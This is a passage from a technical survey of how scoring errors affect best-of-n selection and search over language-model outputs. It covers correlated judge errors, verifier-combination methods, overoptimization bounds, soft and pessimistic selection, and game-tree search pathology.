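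*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. The majority label among 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth at most 2.6.

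The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time on the first dataset. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72.0%. This measure misses items that are hard for language models but easy for people.

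Errors also overlap across the more than 350 models compared in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

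A generator and its scorer can also share errors. A scorer that would make the same mistake as the generator is likely to accept the resulting answer. In the same study, models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

These correlations don't directly determine how much best-of-n loses, which depends on the correlation between the scorers' errors on different candidates for one prompt, after subtracting the error those candidates share. If all the scorers overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, their errors are strongly correlated but the ranking doesn't change.

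### Combining scorers with few labels or none

A simple average gives weak scorers as much influence as strong ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present Weaver, which weights scorers by their estimated accuracy. It first turns each score into a pass or fail. It then estimates each scorer's error rates mainly from how often the scorers agree, using correctness labels for only 1% of the data. If scorers 1 and 2 pass right answers at rates a₁ and a₂ and wrong answers at rates b₁ and b₂, both pass an answer with probability

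p·a₁·a₂ + (1 − p)·b₁·b₂

With enough scorers, these equations determine the unknown rates. The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that the scorers' verdicts are independent of each other once we know whether the answer is right. If two scorers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and Weaver may give them too much weight.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and judges to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 87.7%, compared with 68.4% for a single answer, 72.2% for a majority vote and 91.9% for a perfect scorer. Lee and colleagues reran the published code on one of the benchmarks, the science test GPQA Diamond, and report 64.1% instead of the 72.1% in the original table. This correction would lower the average to about 86%, still a large gain. Adding scorers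 helped more than taking several scores from each one, but the gains diminished as more were added, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to errors that the scorers share on hard examples.

Lee and colleagues measured the correlations between these scorers separately for right and wrong answers. Many were large, some positive and some negative, so the scorers were clearly not conditionally independent. An earlier method that assumes full conditional independence did worse than a simple average in 7 of 10 settings.

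Their own method, FUSE, uses no correctness labels and assumes conditional independence only within each group of three scorers. If this assumption holds for scorers i, j and k, their three-way covariance divided by the covariance of i and j depends only on k, which can be checked without labels. FUSE chooses the pass/fail cutoffs that come closest to meeting this condition, then estimates the scorers' error rates and uses those rates to train a weighted combination of the scorers.

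On the Llama 70B data, FUSE did about as well as Weaver and beat the best single scorer on all five benchmarks, by 13.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. Panels can therefore help much more than they did in Kohli's tests, at least when they combine different kinds of scorers and weight them according to accuracy. The gain was much smaller on 649 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each with at least one right answer among 50 candidates. FUSE reached 54.3%, compared with 53.5% for the best single scorer, 52.1% for a random candidate and 51.4% for a simple average. On a set of olympiad problems, where the scorers were about equally accurate and their errors only mildly correlated, FUSE and the simple average both reached 63.8%.

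FUSE's check can reveal some violations of independence, but passing it doesn't show that the scorers detect correctness. Suppose every scorer responds to whether an answer looks polished, and their verdicts are otherwise independent. The covariances would then meet the condition, and FUSE would learn to select polished answers.

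## What changes if the errors are systematic?

Random-noise models assume that a scorer's errors are spread randomly over the candidates, but the largest errors may fall on the answers the scorer ranks highest. Best-of-n can then fail even if the average error is tiny.

### How rare answers can carry large errors

Huang and colleagues assume only that the scorer has some average squared error over the generator's answers to a prompt. Let δ be the square root of that average. The errors may otherwise be as harmful as possible.

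This example adapts one of their proofs. A generator produces three kinds of answer, and the scorer scores every kind exactly right except the rarest.

| Answer | Share of the generator's answers | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The flawed answers have an error of 1, but they are so rare that δ is only 0.01, the same as if every answer had an error of 0.01. A test on 1,000 labeled answers would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. Best-of-n finds it once n is large enough:

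| Candidates (n) | Chance that a flawed answer appears | Average quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

### Coverage and the safe number of samples

Best-of-n returns any answer at most n times as often as the generator does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average size of the error among selected answers by √n·δ. In the worst case for a given n, errors of about √n·δ fall on answers that the generator writes about once in n draws. Rarer answers would seldom appear among the n samples, and errors this large on more common answers would raise δ.

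More samples also have a benefit, which depends on how often the generator writes good answers. Huang and colleagues measure this by coverage. Take an ideal generator that one would like to match, and let

C = average of (ideal probability of the answer / generator's probability of the answer)

where the average is over the ideal generator's answers. A higher C means that the generator covers good answers less well. In the example, an ideal generator that writes only excellent answers has C = 1/0.05 = 20. For right-or-wrong questions, an ideal generator that keeps only the right answers, in their original proportions, has C = 1/p, where p is the base rate.

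If quality and scores lie between 0 and 1 and n is at least of order C·ln(1/δ), best-of-n falls short of the ideal generator's average quality by at most a constant times

C·ln(1/δ)/n + √n·δ

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, and the second is the harm from scoring errors. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any n there are cases where the shortfall is about √n·δ, up to logarithmic factors. No better guarantee of this kind is therefore possible for best-of-n.

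The second term limits how many samples are safe. Keeping it below 0.1 requires n ≤ (0.1/δ)², so halving the average error δ quadruples the limit, from 25 candidates at δ = 0.02 to 100 at δ = 0.01.

The whole bound is smallest when n is proportional to (C·ln(1/δ)/δ)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then of order (C·δ²·ln(1/δ))^(1/3). No selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below about √C·δ/4. With C = 20 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring unknown constants, best-of-n guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.21, while the lower limit for any rule is about 0.01.

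Best-of-n does better under the stricter condition that no answer is more than C∞ times as common under the ideal generator as under the real one. The first term of the bound then shrinks to e^(−n/C∞), and a well-chosen n brings best-of-n close to the best possible guarantee. For right-or-wrong questions, C∞ and C are both 1/p, so best-of-n is nearly optimal if the developer chooses n well. In the example, both are 20, and the bound is lowest at about 90 candidates, while the true peak is near 106.

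### A rule that stays safe as n grows

Best-of-n uses n both to find good answers and to control how strongly it trusts the scorer. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a pessimistic rule that gives an answer with score S the weight

max(0, (S − λ)/β)

The constant β controls how cautious the rule is, and the rule sets λ so that the average weight over the generator's answers is 1. It then draws answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The resulting distribution maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the generator that grows quickly when a few answers become much more common.

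For a fixed β and a large enough n, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√C·δ + β·C + δ²/β

This bound doesn't depend on n. Setting β = δ/√C makes all three terms equal to √C·δ, the best possible up to a constant. In the three-answer example, β is then 0.0022 and λ is 0.856. Excellent answers get a weight of about 20 and flawed ones a weight of about 65, so the rule returns a flawed answer only 0.6% of the time. The average quality is 0.89 however large n becomes, whereas best-of-n reaches that quality only near its peak.

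The guarantee only sets a floor on the rule's results, so results that start above the floor can still get worse as n grows. Choosing β well also requires estimates of δ and C.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on mathematics and chemistry questions, using 8,192 candidates. They reported the pessimistic rule's results at the best β but didn't tune n for best-of-n. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single answer, with Mistral-7B as the generator.

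| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but gave up part of the gain with the strongest. Huang and colleagues closely examined one GSM8K problem on which ArmoRM scored at least one right answer above every wrong one. Best-of-n with enough samples would always solve that problem, so pessimism could only hurt. They conclude that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

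### Soft best-of-n

A simpler way to trust the scorer less is to choose among the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(S/T). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces this rule and calls it soft best-of-n. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as the temperature T approaches zero and a random draw as T grows. (The rule that adapts to score tails, described earlier, includes it as a special case.)

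If scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n returns any given answer at most e^(1/T) times as often as the generator does, however large n is. By the same argument as before, the average size of the error among selected answers is at most e^(1/(2T))·δ. As n grows, the output approaches the generator's distribution reweighted by e^(S/T), and the KL divergence between them is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. At T = 0.1, that bound is about 5,500/n. These convergence results apply to the distribution of scores, not to true quality.

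In the three-answer example with unlimited samples, average quality is 0.79 at T = 0.1, 0.88 at T = 0.05 and 0.69 at T = 0.02. A high temperature selects too many ordinary answers, and a low one selects too many flawed ones.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the shortfall in true quality. They first convert scores and qualities to ranks between 0 and 1, so that a scorer with the right ranking has no error. They then measure error by

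D = T · ln(average of e^((S − R)²/T))

At high temperatures, D is close to the average squared error. As T approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer. An error of 1 on one answer in 10,000 gives √D = 0.05 at T = 0.2, 0.73 at T = 0.05 and 1 for ordinary best-of-n. The shortfall is at most

√D·(√C_S + √C_R) + √(2·ln(1 + (C_S − 1)/n)) + T·ln C_R

C_R is 1 divided by the generator's chance of writing an answer of the highest quality, and C_S is 1 divided by its chance of writing one with the highest score. The last term is the loss from choosing softly instead of always taking the highest-scoring answer, so it is zero for best-of-n. As n grows, the middle term vanishes and the other terms stay fixed, whereas Huang and colleagues' bound keeps growing.

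A finite bound is still useless if it exceeds the largest possible shortfall, which is 1. In the three-answer example, the highest-scoring answer is so rare that C_S is 10,000, and the first term alone exceeds 1 at every temperature. Soft selection has the better guarantee only if lowering D reduces the bound by more than T·ln C_R adds to it.

Aminian and colleagues tested the rule on prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. They used a 1-billion-parameter generator with up to 256 candidates, and a language model judged true quality. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. Both effects were small, since all the scores stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a strong reward model, scores rose well above 0.5.

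### A scorer that aims at the wrong answer

Worst-case bounds don't say which mistakes a scorer is likely to make. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study one kind of mistake that can be worked out in detail. Each question is a list of features, and the right answer is a number, the weighted sum of those features under the true weights. The generator is a linear regression trained on noisy examples, and its answers to a question follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The scorer has weights of its own, which give a target a, and it scores an answer y by

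S = −(y − a)²

True quality is −(y − t)², where t is the right answer. The system picks a candidate by soft or ordinary best-of-n.

If the scorer's weights are right, so that a = t, best-of-n returns the candidate nearest to the right answer. The nearest of n draws lies at a distance proportional to 1/n, so the average squared error shrinks as 1/n². For large n it is

(π·s²/n²) · e^((m − t)²/s²)

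Doubling the number of samples cuts the error to a quarter. More training data improves the generator and lowers the constant but doesn't change the 1/n² rate.

Suppose that, on one question, the generator's answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the right answer is 1. The table compares a scorer that gives its highest score to the answer 1 with one that gives its highest score to the answer 3.

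| Candidates (n) | Average squared error, target 1 | Average squared error, target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.000009 | 3.82 |

Both scorers at first favor answers above the generator's average, which is toward the right answer. As the number of candidates grows, the second scorer's choices pass the right answer and approach 3, where the squared error is 4. Its choices are best with five candidates and worse than a random draw by the time there are 100.

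The second scorer's error, S − R, equals 4y − 8. Since y is normal, the error is too, and a histogram of the errors would look Gaussian. The downturn occurs because the error and the quality both depend on y. They are not jointly normal, so the earlier proof that Gaussian noise causes no downturn doesn't apply.

A scorer can miss the right answer and still give steady gains. With best-of-n, the calibration curve never falls if

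(a − t)(a − m) ≤ s²/2

In the example, any target between −0.37 and 1.37 meets this condition. A target between the generator's average and the right answer always meets it. With a target of 1.25, the squared error falls steadily toward 0.06.

Halder and Pehlevan find the same division for soft selection. Scorers close to the truth give steady gains as n grows, but with badly misspecified ones performance peaks at a finite n. Lower temperatures shrink the range of scorers that give steady gains, and for a fixed n there can be a best temperature. The best scorer for soft selection can have a target slightly beyond the truth, because in their model the generator's average falls short of the right answer and soft selection moves the output only part of the way toward the scorer's target.

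An experiment on GSM8K tested these patterns with Llama-3-8B as the generator and Mistral-7B as the judge. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples and at an intermediate temperature. Giving the judge a more detailed prompt lowered the best temperature and left the best number of samples almost unchanged, as the linear model suggests for a better scorer. The agreement is only qualitative, and the comparison of prompts used a single set of generated answers. Heavy-tailed errors, or noisier scores for wrong answers, would also make accuracy peak at a finite number of samples, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge's errors were systematic.

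### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers

The pessimistic rule and soft best-of-n apply the same safeguard to all high-scoring answers. Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. A second network learns to predict the features that the reward model computes in its tenth layer. It trains on answers that the generator wrote to GSM8K training problems and needs no correctness labels. The penalty is the squared prediction error, which tends to be larger for unusual answers. The system puts scores and penalties on a common scale, subtracts a multiple of the penalty from each score and picks the answer with the highest result.

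The supporting theory covers the simplified Gaussian case described earlier, in which the reward model also gives weight to irrelevant features. With a large enough penalty on those features, the adjusted score rarely overstates quality. The loss compared with a perfect scorer is then at most about the amount by which the adjusted score understates the best candidate's quality. This amount doesn't grow with n, because the best candidate stands out only in its relevant features and its irrelevant ones are typical.

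The earlier example, in which quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, shows roughly how much the penalty can help. Suppose the penalty equals the size of each error, whether the error is positive or negative. Overrated answers then score exactly their true quality, and underrated ones score below theirs. With 100 candidates, the winner is at least as good as the best of the 50 or so overrated answers, which has an average quality of 2.24. The winner's quality averages 1.77 with the raw score and 2.51 with a perfect scorer.

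The proof for the trained penalty assumes that the candidates contain irrelevant features but the predictor's training answers do not. In the experiments, the same generator produced both, so that assumption fails and the proof does not apply to the results.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and an OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at 512 candidates.

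| Benchmark | Score only | Penalty only | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination nearly removed the downturn and raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer alone worked better than the combination. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top choices were so bad that using its scores made results worse overall.

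Some of the penalty's success as a scorer may come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a simple rule could also do. In the examples that Yu and colleagues show, the penalty favors answers that give the final number in the required format, and they say that this filtering explains part of its benefit on easy problems.

The reward model's features mattered. When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead of those features, accuracy at 512 candidates was 74.9% rather than 81.0% at the same penalty strength. Predictors that fitted the features more closely gave slightly worse results, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well.

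A penalty for unfamiliarity can't correct a mistake that the generator makes often. If many of its wrong answers are polished, and the reward model rewards polish, those answers look familiar and get only a small penalty. The overrated programs on MBPP+, described earlier, may be an example.

### What each model needs to know

| Approach | What a developer needs to know | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
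| Gaussian noise, independent of quality | Score-quality correlation and spread of quality | The gain at every n, if quality is also normal, and no downturn |
| Worst case, best-of-n | Average squared error and coverage | A limit on the shortfall, useful only up to some n |
| Worst case, pessimistic rule | The same two quantities, to set β | A limit that holds at every large enough n |
| Soft best-of-n | Coverage and a measure that stresses large errors | A limit that stops growing with n but may be too high to help |
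| Wrong target | The generator's distribution, the scorer's target and the right answer | The whole curve and the best n, within a linear model |
| Caution | Where the scorer is unreliable | A loss that doesn't grow with n, within a linear Gaussian model |

Worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic for a typical scorer. If a verifier's probabilities of correctness have an average squared error of 0.09, then δ is 0.3, and the harm term √n·δ exceeds 1 at 12 candidates, so the bound is uninformative from there on. But if the verifier is calibrated on the prompt, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. The verifier's squared error then comes from uncertainty that its probabilities correctly reflect, while the bound treats all of that error as if it fell on the answers most likely to be selected. Even in the three-answer example, where the error does fall on such an answer, the shortfall at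 90 candidates is about 0.01, while the bound allows about 0.1 before constants.

Models with random noise can overestimate the quality of the selected answer for the opposite reason. In the same example, the score-quality correlation is 0.993, so the jointly normal model would predict more than 99% of a perfect scorer's gain at every n, but the selected answer's quality falls to zero. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give the same average squared error, yet best-of-n would work almost perfectly because that noise is negligible next to the gap of 0.4 between ordinary and excellent answers. The correlation and the average squared error are therefore not enough to distinguish these two scorers.

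## What changes if the score guides every step of a search?

Best-of-n scores only finished candidates. A search also scores partial solutions, so it can drop weak ones early and use the saved computation on better ones. In beam search, the generator writes several versions of the first step, and the system keeps the few with the highest scores. The generator then continues each of these in several ways, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Greedy search keeps only one version per step. Monte Carlo tree search can return to branches it left earlier. It completes partial solutions and uses the scores of the finished ones to decide which branch to explore next.

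We can define the true quality of a partial solution as the average quality of the solutions the generator would write from that point. If answers are either right or wrong, this average is the chance of success. Outcome value models are trained to estimate that chance, while process reward models are trained to predict whether each step is correct. Their scores can differ because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress toward a solution.

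Early scores predict the final result less well than late ones. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a Qwen generator and its process reward model on 23 sets of math problems. The correlation between scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect scorer would show some of this decline. If half of all partial solutions have a 30% chance of success and the other half 70%, scores that exactly match these chances have a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome.

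### A two-stage example

After the first selection, the surviving partial solutions are no longer a random sample from the generator. Their score errors are positive on average, because overrated candidates are more likely to survive. The effect on later steps depends on whether those errors persist or are redrawn at each step.

Suppose the first half of a solution determines its quality, and that quality and scoring error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The system scores 100 first halves, keeps the top ten, completes and rescores them, and returns the one with the highest second score.

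| | Persistent error | Fresh error |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors' average quality | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Survivors' average first score | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Survivors' average second score | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Winner's average quality | 1.77 | 1.95 |
| Winner's average final score | 3.55 | 3.17 |

If the error is persistent, the second round repeats the first ranking, so the result is the same as for best-of-100 with a single scoring. With fresh error, candidates that were lucky in the first round lose their advantage. Ranking the survivors by the sum of both scores would do slightly better still, but could not exceed 2.05, the result of scoring all 100 candidates twice.

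Search can beat best-of-n sampling even if early scores are much noisier than late ones. Suppose the first score's error has a standard deviation of 2, and the second score has a fresh error with a standard deviation of 1. Writing 100 first halves and ten second halves takes as much text as writing 55 complete solutions. The search returns an average quality of 1.72, compared with 1.62 for best-of-55. If we ignore the compute used for scoring, the search stays ahead as long as the early score's correlation with quality is above about 0.36.

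Fresh error does more harm in longer searches, because each round is another chance to permanently drop a good path. If the only right path has a 95% chance of surviving each of ten independent rounds, it reaches the end about 60% of the time. With persistent error, a path that survives the first round is more likely to survive the later ones. Ranking paths by all their scores so far, instead of the latest score alone, reduces the effect of fresh error. But in tests by Cinquin and colleagues, beam search was about equally accurate either way (71.9% and 71.8%).

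### Shared histories and repeated selection

Continuations of the same partial solution share its text, so they also share part of the scorer's error. As with solutions that share a final answer, this error cancels only when the system compares them with each other. Suppose the search keeps two equally good partial solutions, but the scorer overrates one of them by one point, and the scores of their continuations otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring continuation then comes from the overrated partial solution 76% of the time with one continuation each, 84% with four each, and 89% with ten each. Sampling more continuations reduces the effect of their independent variation but leaves the shared error in place, so descendants of one overrated partial solution can fill the beam.

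Selecting at every step also changes the output much more than selecting once from the same amount of text. Best-of-5 can return a given solution at most five times as often as the generator does. Greedy search that picks the best of five continuations at each of eight steps generates as much text as five complete solutions, but it can return a given solution up to 5⁸ (about 390,000) times as often. Its KL divergence from the generator can reach 8·(ln 5 − 4/5), or about 6.5, the same as the upper bound for best-of-1,760. This larger change helps when right solutions are rare and the scorer rates their early steps highly, but it also lets search find rare, badly overrated solutions that best-of-n would almost never draw.

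### When deeper search makes worse moves

Decades earlier, researchers studying game-playing programs debated how scoring errors affect search. A chess program typically looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and passes these scores back to the current position. It takes the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, so the method is called minimax search. Deeper search makes chess programs play better in practice, but early mathematical models predicted that it could make them worse.

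In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) showed this in a game that Judea Pearl had designed to study search procedures. The board is a grid of squares filled at random with 1s and 0s. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. The program scores a position by counting its 1s, and this score becomes much more accurate near the end of the game. In long enough games, looking further ahead still made the program less likely to choose a winning move.

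*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares two games. In the first, the players can cut the board into more than two parts. In the second, each move adds or subtracts a point at random and the final total decides the winner, so positions a move apart have similar strength. The table shows how often the program chose a winning move over a losing one with five options per turn and seven moves left. Random choice would be right 50% of the time.

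| Moves searched | Independent squares | Similar neighboring positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Nau also proved that deeper search can fail through ties. Suppose every position has at least some minimum chance of receiving the highest possible score, whatever scores the other positions at the same depth receive. If there are enough options per turn, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all the available moves get that top score, so the program has to choose at random. Nau reports a related result by Pearl for another class of games, in which deeper search does harm unless the scoring error falls by more than half with each extra level. Adding random early endings to these games removes the problem.

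### Which noise assumption makes the difference?

Most of these models allowed only two true values for a position, a win or a loss. In *Is real-valued minimax pathological?*, Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2006) used real numbers for both true values and noisy scores, and found that deeper search did no harm in their experiments. The doctoral thesis *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (Luštrek, 2007) reports the same result when the values of nearby positions are independent, so deeper search can help even when neighboring positions are not similar.

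The key assumption is which kind of error stays constant with depth. A simple win-or-loss model gives each verdict the same chance of being wrong at every depth, while the real-valued model gives the numerical scores an error of constant spread. These assumptions differ because minimax narrows the range of true values as it passes them up the tree. Positions near the current move then tend to lie closer to the boundary between a win and a loss, where the same numerical error reverses more verdicts. For example, a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2 reverses the verdict 31% of the time if the true value is 0.1 from the boundary, but only 2% of the time if it is 0.4 away.

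With constant numerical noise, win-or-loss verdicts therefore become more reliable at greater depth. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko conclude in *Why Minimax Works* (2005) that this drop in the chance of error is enough to remove the pathology, even if the game tree has no special properties. This is compatible with Pearl's result that deeper search fails if the error falls too slowly.

Luštrek attributes the benefit of minimax to how the scores of neighboring positions interact. The higher of two scores can have a smaller random error than either score alone. If two positions have the same true value and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher score has a standard deviation of 0.83. It also overstates the true value by 0.56 on average, but this overstatement cancels when it is the same for every competing move.

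A search for a solution to a math problem has no opponent, so it is closer to pathfinding than to chess. According to Luštrek, researchers know mostly from theory that deeper minimax search can do harm, but they have observed such harm in practice in searches without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much*, by Luštrek and Bulitko, studies this harm in pathfinding, where a program looks a limited distance ahead and roughly estimates the rest of the route.

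### Does Gaussian noise limit the width of a beam?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply the usual noise model to beam search for language models. At each selection, they assume one right candidate and n − 1 wrong ones, a quality gap of Δ between them, and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. The best wrong score is about σ·√(2 ln(n − 1)) above the wrong candidates' average, while the single right candidate gets no such boost. Setting the boost equal to the gap gives the largest useful number of candidates:

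n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

If Δ = σ, n̂ is about 2.6, and if Δ = 2.33σ, it is about 16. In their version of beam search, a width of k produces k² candidates at each step, so a width of 4 produces 16 candidates.

This limit depends on assuming that exactly one candidate is right, however many the generator writes. Every extra candidate is then wrong, so accuracy would fall with n for any scorer whose errors could let a wrong candidate win. In the earlier comparison of error distributions, a fixed share of draws was right, so extra draws also gave right candidates more chances at a lucky score, and accuracy kept rising under independent Gaussian noise. Dalal and colleagues present their assumption as the hardest case and their limit as a lower bound on the safe width, so the limit doesn't show that a wider beam would do worse in practice.

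They tested beam widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. They scored the text with either a process reward model or perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the generator's own predictions (lower is better). Each cell shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Scorer | Generator | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
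| Perplexity | Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Process reward model | Qwen | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Process reward model | Llama | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Process reward model | Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

The results support the claim that a better scorer makes a wider beam more useful, but they don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ independently. The two declines under perplexity are each less than 1.5 times their standard errors, if we treat the runs at different widths as independent. If the declines are real, independent noise probably didn't cause them, because it would make selection less useful but not harmful. Perplexity may favor wrong steps that read smoothly. It also covered the whole text so far, so a fluent early mistake could keep raising a path's score.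 The process reward model's score covered only the latest step.

Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the gap between the top two scores. On biology questions scored by perplexity, the gap was below 0.1 in 44.3% of selections, and they interpret these selections as nearly random. A small gap is only a warning sign, because two equally good candidates should also have similar scores.

### Search compared with repeated sampling

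*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that verifier-guided search helped on medium-difficulty problems but could hurt on easy ones at large budgets. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently, on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. The table shows how many percentage points beam search was ahead or behind at each difficulty level of the MATH benchmark, with a DeepSeekMath generator.

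| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search fell behind despite using more computation. The generator wrote eight continuations for every path that search kept, so search produced roughly eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions. When the training data excluded problems of level 4 or level 5, the losses at those levels grew by 6.5 and 8.9 percentage points with the outcome value model, and by 2.3 and 1.3 points with the process reward model.

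Coverage is the right measure when a reliable checker can identify a correct solution at the end, as in formal theorem proving. Without such a checker, a learned scorer has to choose among the 32 solutions, and lower coverage does not always mean lower accuracy. A beam of similar solutions has low coverage, but the solution chosen from it may still be better than a random sample.

To find out why search failed, Yu, Li and Wang had the generator complete each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, there were valid partial solutions, but the search discarded all of them at some step. Some of them may have had only a small chance of success, since on MATH one right completion out of 16 was enough to count as valid.

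Choosing survivors at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), kept at least one valid path more often than keeping the highest-scoring candidates. At a temperature T of 10, the improvement on MATH was 6.1 percentage points. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the top candidate is then at most 1.11 times as likely to be drawn as the bottom one, so the draw is almost uniform. The result makes sense if the top candidates tend to share the same mistake, because a more varied set of eight survivors can then be more likely to include a valid path, even if its average quality is lower.

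Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the returned answer instead of coverage. Choosing among eight complete solutions by their final scores gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, while a perfect choice among the eight would have reached 79.8%. Beam search reached up to 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither was significantly worse than choosing by final score, but both generated considerably more text. Greedy search did no better with 20 continuations per step than with six (71.2% and 71.6%), so a shortage of candidates was probably not its main problem.

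### Scoring partial solutions more carefully

Averaging several scores of each partial solution reduces fresh error before the system discards anything. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how far this can help when a model judges its own finished answers. For a pair of one right and one wrong answer, let q be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

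q = q² + q(1 − q)

The squared bias, q², is large when the judge usually ranks the pair the wrong way, and the variance, q(1 − q), is large when the ranking often changes between runs. With more rounds of scoring, the variance kept falling while the squared bias leveled off. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that its share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

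Changing how answers were presented to the judge removed some errors that repeated scoring could not. On one math problem, a wrong solution assumed without justification that all the unknowns were greater than 1. It received 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 runs when scored alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 runs when scored in random groups of four. In one of these groups, the judge found the faulty assumption after comparing the different final answers.

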